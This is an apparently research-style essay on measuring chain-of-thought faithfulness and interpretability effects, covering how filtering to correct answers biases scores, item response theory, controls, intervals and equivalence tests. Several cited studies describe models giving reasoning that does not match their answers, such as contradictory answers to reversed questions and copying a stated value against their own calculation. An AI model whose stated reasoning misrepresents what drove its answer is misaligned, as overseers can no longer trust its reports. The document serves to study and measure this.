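Measuring how the filter changes a faithfulness score requires scoring the wrong answers too. This is usually difficult because, after an edit to a question or its reasoning, nobody knows exactly which answer should follow. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, avoid this difficulty by using computer-generated arithmetic problems. Each problem is a dependency graph, a list of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. A very short one could be S1 = 4 + 3, S2 = S1 × 2, S3 =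 S2 − 5, with 9 as the answer.

The model first solves the original problem. In a separate prompt, it gets the same problem with one intermediate value replaced, for example "S2 = 20 (given)". A program recalculates everything that depends on this value and gets the new answer, 15. If the model also answers 15, its response to the edit counts as appropriate. A model that miscalculated the original problem and answered 11 can still respond appropriately to the edit, so every problem gets a score.

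The two prompts are separate, so the model never sees its earlier reasoning. The test measures whether the model works out the consequences of a changed step, which is a narrower question than whether its answer depended on the reasoning it wrote. This matters little for studying the filter, because the arithmetic of selection is the same for any score.

### The selection gap

Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let A be 1 if the response to the edit is appropriate and 0 otherwise. The average score on all problems is E[A]. On correctly answered problems it is E[AC]/E[C], because AC is 1 only when both are 1. The selection gap is the second average minus the first:

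gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A]·E[C]) / E[C]

= Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The last line uses the definition of covariance and the fact that E[C] is the probability of a correct answer. The formula holds regardless of how the model works. The filter raises the score if appropriate responses are more common among correctly answered problems than among the others, and lowers it if they are less common.

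Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 attempted 1,000 problems. It got both versions right for 299, only the original for 216, only the edited version for 208 and neither for 277. The covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.0379, and dividing by 0.515 gives a gap of 7.4 percentage points.

The same gap can also be written as

gap = share of wrong answers × (score on correct answers − score on wrong answers)

For GLM-5.3, this is 0.485 × (58.1% − 42.9%), again 7.4 points. The gap can therefore never exceed the share of wrong answers. At 95% accuracy, the filter can raise the score by at most 5 points, but at 30% accuracy it could raise it by as much as 70. Researchers filter mainly because of weak models, whose scores the filter can distort most.

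### Results for six models

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Score, all answers | Score, correct answers | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
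| Qwen3.8-Max | 20 | 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 17 | 100% | 52.9% | 52.9% | 0 |

The gap is positive for all four models that made errors, but not significant for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A test that pools the four models gives a p-value below 0.000001, or 0.025 without GLM-5.3. Pan and Pan counted missing or unreadable responses to the edit as inappropriate. Leaving these out lowers each gap by less than a point.

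Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite are controls. They answered every original problem correctly, so the filter removed nothing and the gap had to be zero. Both models still failed on at least 40% of the edited problems, which shows that the score differs from accuracy.

Filtering also changes the order of the models. Among the four that made errors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest score on all answers but the third-highest on correct ones, behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3. These three filtered scores are within a point of each other, so the new order may be due to chance. But filtering removed most of the 5-point spread between these models.

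All of this evidence comes from synthetic arithmetic. Pan and Pan also tried logic circuits, but the models solved nearly all of them, even one with 300 gates, which left too few wrong answers to study. Natural-language questions provide some less direct evidence. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts labelled chains of thought from four models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. They judged 605 of the 790 chains with correct answers to be faithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers. Scoring only the correct answers therefore raises the share of faithful chains from 67.1% to 76.6%, a difference of 9.5 points. Part of this difference may come from pooling models and subjects of different difficulty, and visible errors in a solution may have influenced the experts.

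Liu and colleagues also found that in Qwen3-30B, one component of their unfaithfulness measure was higher for wrong answers on all three datasets they highlight. If we ignore ties, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher value than a randomly chosen correct one between 63% and 76% of the time. Keeping only correct answers would make this model look more faithful on that component.

### Easier questions and shortcuts

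The simplest explanation for a positive gap is that the problems a model answers correctly tend to be easier, and models may respond better to edits on easy problems. In GLM-5.3's results, problems with one or two editable operations make up 22% of all problems but 30% of the correctly answered ones. The model responded appropriately to 84% of the edits on these short problems and 41% of the edits on longer ones.

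To estimate how much this contributes, Pan and Pan group the problems by number of operations and split the covariance into two parts:

Cov(A, C) = covariance of the group averages of A and C + average covariance within groups

Differences between groups account for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap (3.1 of the 7.4 points), with a 95% interval from 27% to 69%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the share is 21.9%, but the interval is too wide to be useful.

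The number of operations is only a rough measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3 was least accurate (30%) on problems with 11 operations, the most in the set, but it handled edits better on those than on problems with three to eight operations. When Pan and Pan grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share fell from 42.8% to 26.6%. The rest of the gap may therefore reflect difficulty that neither grouping captures.

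Shortcuts can produce a gap even when all questions are equally hard. Suppose a model works through half of the problems and, independently, has a usable shortcut on half of them, such as a result stated in the prompt that it can copy. It answers correctly only when it works the problem through or has a shortcut, and always does so in those cases, so its accuracy is 75%. It responds appropriately to an edit only on the problems it works through, which are 50% of the total. These make up 50/75, or 67%, of its correct answers, so scoring only correct answers raises the rate of appropriate responses by 17 percentage points.

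Pan and Pan included such a stated result in their problems. It matched the correct answer about 70% of the time and stayed the same after the edit, so a model that copied it would fail on the edited version. Their detector found no copying in the main experiment, although it cannot detect a model that silently copies a correct value. They also used each model's accuracy and score to calculate the gap that a simple mixture of reasoning and shortcuts would produce. The predicted gaps ranged from 12 to 56 points, six to twelve times the measured ones, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the calculation required a negative share of shortcuts. The shortcut explanation is therefore possible in principle, but these results do not support it.

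In a separate small experiment, Pan and Pan told models to rely on the stated value. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the value in all 12 cases where it was wrong. In one of these cases, the reasoning reached the correct result, but the model still gave the copied value as its answer. A faithfulness study should catch this kind of mismatch, but a filter for correct answers would remove all 12 cases.

The filter would also have removed the evidence from another experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It also mostly answered "no" to the reverse question, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The evidence of unfaithfulness is the contradiction between the two answers,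 one of which must be wrong. The circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested failed to reproduce most of the model's errors, so the filter would have made them look much better.

### Two models, two sets of questions

Scoring only correct answers gives each model its own set of questions. Of 215 Putnam problems, the six models in Arcuschin and colleagues' study solved between 41 (Qwen 72B) and 172 (DeepSeek R1), so at least 131 of the problems used to score R1 were not used to score Qwen. The study paired a reasoning model with an ordinary model from each of three developers, and in all three pairs the reasoning model's correct solutions contained fewer illogical shortcuts.

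The filter could have influenced this result in either direction. The reasoning models solved more problems, probably including harder ones. If models take more shortcuts on hard problems, the filter put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. But a weaker model may get a hard problem right because of an illogical jump, in which case the filter selects its worst reasoning. Comparing the two models in each pair on problems that both solved would remove the difference in questions.

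Jia and Mu's comparison has the same weakness. Planted mistakes on GSM8K misled Gemma 2 and the DeepSeek model about equally often, but the DeepSeek model had solved fewer than half as many questions, so its score probably comes from an easier set of questions.

Scoring only the questions a model answers correctly can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two models are each given 100 easy and 100 hard questions. Within each kind of question, a model's reasoning is equally likely to be faithful whether its answer is right or wrong, which isolates the effect of difficulty.

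| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered correctly | 90 | 90 |
| Hard questions answered correctly | 10 | 90 |
| Faithful on easy questions | 80% | 90% |
| Faithful on hard questions | 40% | 50% |
| Faithful on all questions | 60% | 70% |
| Faithful on correctly answered questions | 76% | 70% |

The stronger model is 10 points more faithful on both easy and hard questions, but it appears 6 points less faithful after filtering. This is because nine tenths of the weaker model's correct answers are to easy questions, compared with half of the stronger model's.

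Shortcuts alone seem less likely to reverse a ranking. In Pan and Pan's simulations, the filter reversed the order of two models in 41% of the combinations they tried when reasoning without a shortcut succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, and in almost none when it succeeded once in ten.

### Filters that select on something else

Pan and Pan reviewed the protocols of 18 papers and found several kinds of filter that are easy to confuse. They chose the papers by hand, so the review doesn't show how common each kind is.

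| Filter | Answers it keeps | Questions it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only | Those that match the right answer | Ones that are easy for the model |
| Answer changed | Those that moved to a hinted answer | Ones on which the model was undecided |
| Answers agree | Those that are the same with and without written reasoning | Ones for which the model doesn't need written reasoning |

Hint tests score only the questions where the hint changed the model's answer. Chua and Evans (2025) report in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that, among answers influenced by a hint, DeepSeek R1 described the influence 59% of the time and an ordinary DeepSeek model 7%. These answers may be right or wrong, depending on whether the hint pointed to the right answer.

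Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, train a model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then ask the question again without written reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the reasoning as faithful. They use the answers-agree filter, keeping only questions on which the original model gives the same answer, right or wrong, with and without written reasoning. They can claim that the model reasons the same way both times only if the two answers match.

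They also planted mistakes in the written reasoning on the same questions. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, forgetting a step changed the answer more often than planting a mistake did. They suggest that tests that only edit the text may therefore underestimate faithfulness. But the filter had already removed every question on which written reasoning changed the answer. Editing the text probably has less effect on the remaining questions, so the comparison favours the forgetting test.

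Studies can also combine filters. Zaman and Srivastava applied the forgetting test to chains of thought that had failed a hint test. Their forgetting-test results cover only cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint, and the model gave the hinted answer even without reasoning.

A filter may select for correctness even when correctness is not a stated criterion. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) insert flawed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer and test whether the model follows it or explicitly rejects it. They exclude questions on which the model's own reasoning already supported that wrong answer, because agreement would then be uninformative. On tasks with only two possible answers, this is almost the same as keeping only the questions the model answers correctly. On one such task, deciding whether a scientific paper is acceptable, only 34% to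 45% of the questions remained for most models.

Han and colleagues publish, for every model and task, the share of questions that remain, so readers can see where two scores are based on very different selections. They also report almost no correlation between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for model and task (r = 0.09). This doesn't rule out a selection gap, because they compared task averages, while the gap depends on individual questions.

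### When to keep the filter

Filtering is right when the claim is about correct answers. For example, someone who checks a model's final results and uses only the correct ones may want to know how many of the accompanying proofs contain unsound steps. Arcuschin and colleagues' rate measures this, as long as readers treat it as a share of correct solutions and not as a general property of the model.

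Scoring only correct answers can also be unavoidable. For most natural-language questions, no program can compute the right response to an edit, and even where one can, a score on a wrong answer can be hard to interpret. The models in Pan and Pan's main experiment responded appropriately to between 38% and 51% of the edits on problems they had first got wrong. They may have followed part of the calculation correctly, or made a mistake the first time that they didn't repeat. Pan and Pan recommend using all answers when every response can be scored, and otherwise stating which answers the score covers.

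Excluding the questions a model gets wrong does less harm when researchers compare several explanation methods on that one model, because they still score every method on the same questions. The method that best explains the model's correct answers may still not be the best at explaining its errors.

To compare correct and incorrect reasoning, researchers can hold difficulty constant instead of discarding incorrect answers. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model attempt 1,000 mathematics problems ten times each and chose ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each, so differences between the two groups cannot come from the choice of problems. However, the results describe only problems that this model solves some of the time, and a stronger or weaker model would need different ones.

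## How to design a measurement for weak and strong models alike

Suppose researchers have found ten attention heads in a small language model that seem to carry numbers to the position of the answer, and ten such heads in a large model. They want to know whether the heads matter equally in both models. Their test has 500 multiple-choice questions, each asking for the sum of four numbers and offering four answers. The small model gets 30% right and the large one 97%. When the researchers ablate the heads, accuracy falls to 28% and 95%. Both models lose two points, but this isn't enough to conclude that the heads matter little in either model, or that they matter equally in both. This invented study is used below to show how the researchers could have found out how much the heads matter in each model.

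### Compare the largest possible change with the smallest detectable one

Guessing gives 25%, so the small model can lose at most 5 points. The researchers need to know whether 500 questions are enough to detect such a loss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a test will detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. For right-or-wrong answers to the same questions before and after an intervention, it is approximately

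smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(share of answers that switch between right and wrong / number of questions)

If the ablation destroys the small model's ability and the model guesses afresh, about 40% of its answers will switch, and the smallest effect the test can reliably detect is 7.9 points. The experiment would probably have missed even a complete loss of ability. Reliably detecting a 5-point fall would take about 1,260 questions. The large model could lose 72 points. If 4% of its answers switch, the test can reliably detect a fall of 2.5 points, so the measured fall of 2 points is just below that limit.

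This check requires one run without the intervention and a small pilot with it. Having the model answer each question several times and averaging the scores also makes smaller effects detectable. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can turn intermediate chances of success into 0% or 100%, which increases the differences between questions.

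Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for the grouping of questions by passage. Several truncation points in one chain of thought also form a group of this kind.

Accuracy near chance may also result from the scoring method. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy on school mathematics rose from 23% to 57%.

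### Adjust the difficulty until each model has room

The researchers can make the sums shorter for the small model and longer for the large one. They measure accuracy at every length:

| Numbers added | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 70% | 45% | 30% | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| Large model | 99.8% | 99% | 97% | 86% | 68% | 47% |

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human tests, explains which of these lengths are most useful. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version in which the probability of a right answer is

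p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how steeply p rises with ability. The more information a question provides, the more precisely its answer locates the model's ability:

information = a² × p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is again the slope of the sigmoid, so information is highest when the model has a 50% chance of success.

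With four options, p levels off at the guessing rate c = 0.25 instead of 0, and the formula becomes

information = a² × ((p − c)/(1 − c))² × (1 − p)/p

A question is most informative when the model's accuracy is about 68%. One question at that level provides more information than five at 97%, and about as much as 15 at 30%. The same holds for measuring an ablation's effect if the ablation acts like a loss of ability. Two-number sums for the small model and eight-number sums for the large one are therefore close to ideal.

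When researchers can't generate questions to specification, they can use item response theory (IRT) to select them from an existing test. Hofmann and colleagues estimated each question's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) from the results of 102 language models. They then repeatedly gave each new model the question that was most informative at its current estimated ability. Ten questions chosen this way predicted a model's rank on a related test with an average error of 10.1 ranks, compared with 16.9 for accuracy on 100 random questions. The method also nearly always avoided questions with a wrong answer key, which matters near the ceiling, where such questions can make up many of a model's apparent errors.

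The questions that are most informative about weak models differ from those that are most informative about strong ones. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected the most informative half of a set of school mathematics questions twice, once for a low ability level and once for a high one. The two halves shared about 38% of their questions, while two random halves would share 50% on average.

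The main drawback of IRT is that it needs results from many models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that asking one model repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't add a new test-taker. In their simulations, adding models improved the estimates for each question faster when those models supplied the probability of the right answer rather than only a right or wrong answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) stabilises its estimates with assumptions about which values of a and b are plausible, and checks the estimates by fitting two halves of the models separately. The scale also has an upper limit, because all questions that none of the original models solved get the same maximum difficulty. It therefore cannot separate newer models that solve some of them.

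Difficulty levels set with one model may not fit another. The puzzle benchmark *NOLLI* (2026) set easy, medium and hard levels using Qwen3.5-27B. On English ciphers, Qwen solved 73%, 55% and 22%, while a DeepSeek model solved 93%, 91% and 49%, so the medium level was barely harder than the easy one for DeepSeek. This is one reason to measure and publish the whole curve for each model. Another is that researchers who report only one length could pick the length that gives the result they prefer.

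### Read an unbounded output and report behaviour beside it

The researchers measure the effect itself as the logit of the right option minus the average logit of the three wrong ones. This difference is zero if the model has no preference, and it has no upper limit. On four-number sums, the ablation lowers it from 5.00 to 4.50 in the large model and from 0.12 to 0.07 in the small one. Accuracy falls by two points in both models, but the logit difference falls ten times as much in the large one.

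A graded measure can detect a difference that a model's answers miss. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer, so its answers had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. However, its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

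Reading probabilities or logits also removes the noise that sampling answers adds. In one of Miller's examples, this cuts the variance of the average score by two thirds. But some companies don't provide these numbers, and a model that writes out its reasoning has no single next-token probability for its answer. Researchers must then sample repeatedly, which produces a bounded score again.

Accuracy still belongs in the report, because users see answers, not logits. A half-logit drop may matter for understanding the mechanism but make no difference to users. Answers and probabilities can also come from different test procedures. Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from one leaderboard with right-or-wrong results from another and found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the two.

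### Fix both anchors and a minimum denominator in advance

To compare what share the ten heads contribute, the researchers divide the effect of ablating them by the total effect of ablating all the heads. Both ablations replace activations with averages over other sums of the same length. The researchers decide in advance to report a share only if the total effect is at least 0.5 logits and at least three times its standard error. Without a rule set in advance, they could try several denominators and keep the one that gave the most striking percentage.

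| Model | Numbers added | Accuracy before and after | Total effect (logits) | Effect of ten heads (logits) | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 70% → 35% | 1.50 | 0.90 | 60% (52–68%) |
| Small | 4 | 30% → 28% | 0.12 | 0.05 | Not measurable |
| Large | 2 | 99.8% → 99.6% | 7.50 | 0.60 | 8% (7–9%) |
| Large | 4 | 97% → 95% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 10% (8–12%) |
| Large | 8 | 68% → 37% | 1.50 | 0.87 | 58% (50–66%) |

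Without the rule, they would have reported a share of 42% for the small model on four-number sums. The total effect there is 0.12 logits with a standard error of 0.07, so it may well be zero. The rule excludes that comparison, so they would miss any real effect there.

The anchors also need checking, because the one that should represent total loss may not be the worst possible result. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found that removing the IOI circuit from GPT-2 small did more damage than removing everything. This happened when they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they set them to zero. When an anchor isn't the worst possible result, shares above 100% are to be expected.

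### Add a positive and a negative control

A positive control is an intervention with a known effect. If the experiment misses that effect, it could have missed the one under study too. Ferrara's models could not tell altered runs from unaltered ones, so Ferrara tested a model fine-tuned to report such changes. That model classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly. The experiment can therefore detect a strong effect, but it might still miss a weak one.

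A good positive control is therefore about as small as the smallest effect that matters. In the invented study, the researchers replace one of the numbers inside the model with another, but only on 50 of the 500 questions. They know from separate questions that each replacement lowers the small model's result by an average of 1.4 logits on two-number sums, so the average over all 500 questions should fall by 0.14. They detect this easily, since the standard error is about 0.02. On four-number sums, the expected fall is 0.01 logits, which is no larger than its standard error, so the control fails there, as the small total effect suggested it would.

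A negative control shows what score the method gives when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. It recommends running the same analysis on models with random weights, on models with only one random block, or with shuffled labels. Several of these controls need only one run of the model. If the real result beats all B random versions, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05.

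To show that a circuit is better than most random ones, Shi and colleagues test whether it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The test needs at least 29 random circuits, because with fewer, even a circuit that beat them all would not pass at the 5% level. With 100 random circuits, it must beat at least 96. The IOI circuit did significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections.

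Their stricter tests compare a circuit with an ideal. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test checks whether the rest of the model still has information about the task after the circuit is removed. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing one the researchers added at random. Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests, which serves as a positive control. The IOI circuit failed all three, and about a fifth of its connections could be removed with little effect.

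Negative controls can also mislead if they are too easy to beat. According to *Phantom Evidence* (2026), it is sometimes impossible to remove only the property of interest without changing anything else. Ferrara tried to make random changes disrupt the output as much as the real ones did, but fully succeeded for only one of the eight models. In the invented study, the researchers ablate 100 random sets of ten heads from the same layers. The largest effect is 0.31 logits for the small model on two-number sums and 0.35 for the large model on eight-number sums, far below the 0.90 and 0.87 for the chosen heads.

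### Report results by accuracy group, with counts

An average can hide that an effect comes almost entirely from easy or hard questions, so the researchers also report the effect separately for groups of questions, sorted by how reliably the model answers them. They must not form these groups from the same run that measures the effect. Of the small model's 150 correct answers on four-number sums, about 33 reflect knowledge and 117 are lucky guesses. If an ablation only made the model guess again on the questions it doesn't know, the model would get just 62 or 63 of these 150 right, and its accuracy on them would appear to fall from 100% to 42%.

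The researchers therefore ask five reworded versions of each question in advance. On two-number sums, the small model is right all five times on 210 questions, two to four times on 220, and at most once on 70. The ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.15, 0.80 and 0.46 in these groups, so the heads matter most where the model is reliable. For the large model on four-number sums, the groups contain 470, 22 and 8 questions. Because the large model makes so few errors, this experiment provides almost no evidence about how it gets sums wrong.

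This takes five extra runs per question and widens the intervals within each group. But it lets readers see the questions that a filter for correct answers would have dropped, and therefore the selection gap that Pan and Pan measured.

### Use suitable intervals and test claims of no effect

Miller recommends the standard error bar, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the error bar is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 97 of 100 questions right, the interval runs from 93.7% to 100.3%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. If it gets 20 of 20 right, the interval has no width. In simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

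Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, which gives 91.5% to 99.0% for 97 out of 100, or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. After S right answers to N questions, the probability of each accuracy follows a beta distribution:

accuracy ~ Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution, which runs from 84% to 99.9% for a result of 20 out of 20. These methods take almost no computation, and they matter even in large studies when researchers split the questions into groups.

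A claim that an intervention has no effect needs an equivalence test. Researchers declare a margin m, the largest difference they consider negligible, and try to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), rejects this hypothesis if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m. By contrast, a circuit passes Shi and colleagues' tests for equivalence and independence when they find no difference, so a small sample makes passing easier.

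Equivalence tests can need many questions. For two models that answer the same questions, Singh calculates

number of questions = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of questions on which only one model is right / m²

Singh compared two compressed versions of a model on 1,000 mathematics questions. Their accuracies were 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of the questions one was right and the other wrong. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,730 questions, which is too few for Singh's target of an 80% chance of success. Both one-sided tests have to succeed, and the chance of that is only about 60% even if the true difference is zero. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula corrects this and raises the number to about 3,780. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

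The margin also has to fit the headroom. A margin of 5 points would be useless for the small model on four-number sums, because its accuracy cannot fall by more than 5 points. *NOLLI* reports equivalence between its English and Korean puzzles, with a margin of 10 points, only for the 12 models that were not at floor. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points for eight models at ceiling and repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. It justifies the choice by the gap of 30 to 48 points between these models and the next group. That is reasonable for choosing between the groups, but near a ceiling a 5-point margin can hide large relative differences, since models with error rates of 1% and 4% would count as equivalent.

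Equivalence tests benefit from a positive control too. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route text to specialised subnetworks. All ten pairs of variants were equivalent within a margin of 0.03 in loss. A different type of router had a loss 0.033 lower than the best variant's and failed the same test, so the test could detect a difference of that size. With the paper's wider margin of 0.05, that router would also have passed.

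Ferrara supports its null result with an equivalence test. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the models' answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, and the test bounded their advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence of no advantage than a non-significant difference, but it covers only the answers. When a model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5-7B did, its runs add no variation and can make such a bound look tighter, even if the model's confidence contains a signal.

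In the invented study, the heads' share of the work is 60% for the small model on two-number sums and 58% for the large model on eight-number sums. The researchers had declared an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. With 500 questions per model, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −7 to 11 points, so they cannot yet claim equivalence. They calculate that they need about 1,400 questions per model and test 1,500 new ones. The difference is again 2 points, but the interval now runs from −3 to 7, so the shares at matched accuracy are equivalent within the declared margin.

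### Say "not measurable here" when the conditions fail

Researchers often describe very different outcomes as "no effect". The checks above let them be more precise.

| Outcome | What to report |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval excludes zero, and the effect exceeds those of the negative controls | An effect, with its size and interval |
| The 90% interval lies within the margin, and the positive control worked | No effect larger than the margin |
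| The interval is too wide for either claim, but the positive control worked | Inconclusive, with the number of questions needed |
| The largest possible change is too small to detect, the denominator is below its minimum, or the positive control failed | Not measurable here |

If an interval excludes zero and lies within the margin, the effect is real but negligible. *NOLLI* found this for four models, whose scores in the two languages differed significantly but by less than 5 points.

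For the small model on four-number sums, the right report is "not measurable here", together with its accuracy of 30%, the total effect of 0.12 logits and the failed control. More questions could make the total effect measurable, but using easier sums would take less work. Reporting results this way leaves gaps in the table, which may make the paper harder to publish. Readers often can't tell which outcome a published claim is based on. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with a margin set in advance, and five included too little information for any numerical check.

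### Objections to matching difficulty and accuracy

Matching difficulty can change the task, because adding eight numbers requires a running total and adding two does not. In the large model, the heads' share rises from 10% on four-number sums to 58% on eight-number sums. The model may rely on the heads more whenever it is less certain, or longer sums may require it to carry more numbers. Hofmann and colleagues' version of IRT doesn't settle which, because it places all questions in a test on a single scale of difficulty, whatever makes them hard.

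The researchers can separate the two explanations by making sums harder in another way. They could give the large model only two numbers, with enough digits to bring its accuracy down to 68%. If the heads' share is again near 58%, the number of terms does not explain the higher share. If it stays near 10%, the match between the models on two-number and eight-number sums is weak evidence of a common mechanism. This test requires a second difficulty curve and a second set of controls. If a task cannot be made harder in a second way, the researchers should claim their result only for the tasks they tested, not for "arithmetic".

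Matching the models on accuracy can also hide differences that matter. On the same two-number sums, the heads account for 60% of the logit difference in the small model and 8% in the large one. Someone who wants to know whether damage to these heads would affect ordinary use needs this comparison. It is possible because the logit difference still has room to change in the large model, although accuracy does not. The choice of scale also matters, because the absolute effects, 0.90 and 0.60 logits, are much closer than the percentages.

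If the mechanism under study helps make a model accurate, comparing models only where their accuracy is equal removes part of the difference the researchers want to explain. This would happen if the large model were better at arithmetic because it had extra heads that do the same job. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean equal behaviour. Among 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, Singh found 145 with identical accuracy, and in 128 of these the two models were right on different questions.

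The invented study should therefore report both comparisons. The comparison on identical questions describes how the models differ on a task that people might give to either. The comparison at matched accuracy tests whether that difference remains when the task is about equally hard for both.
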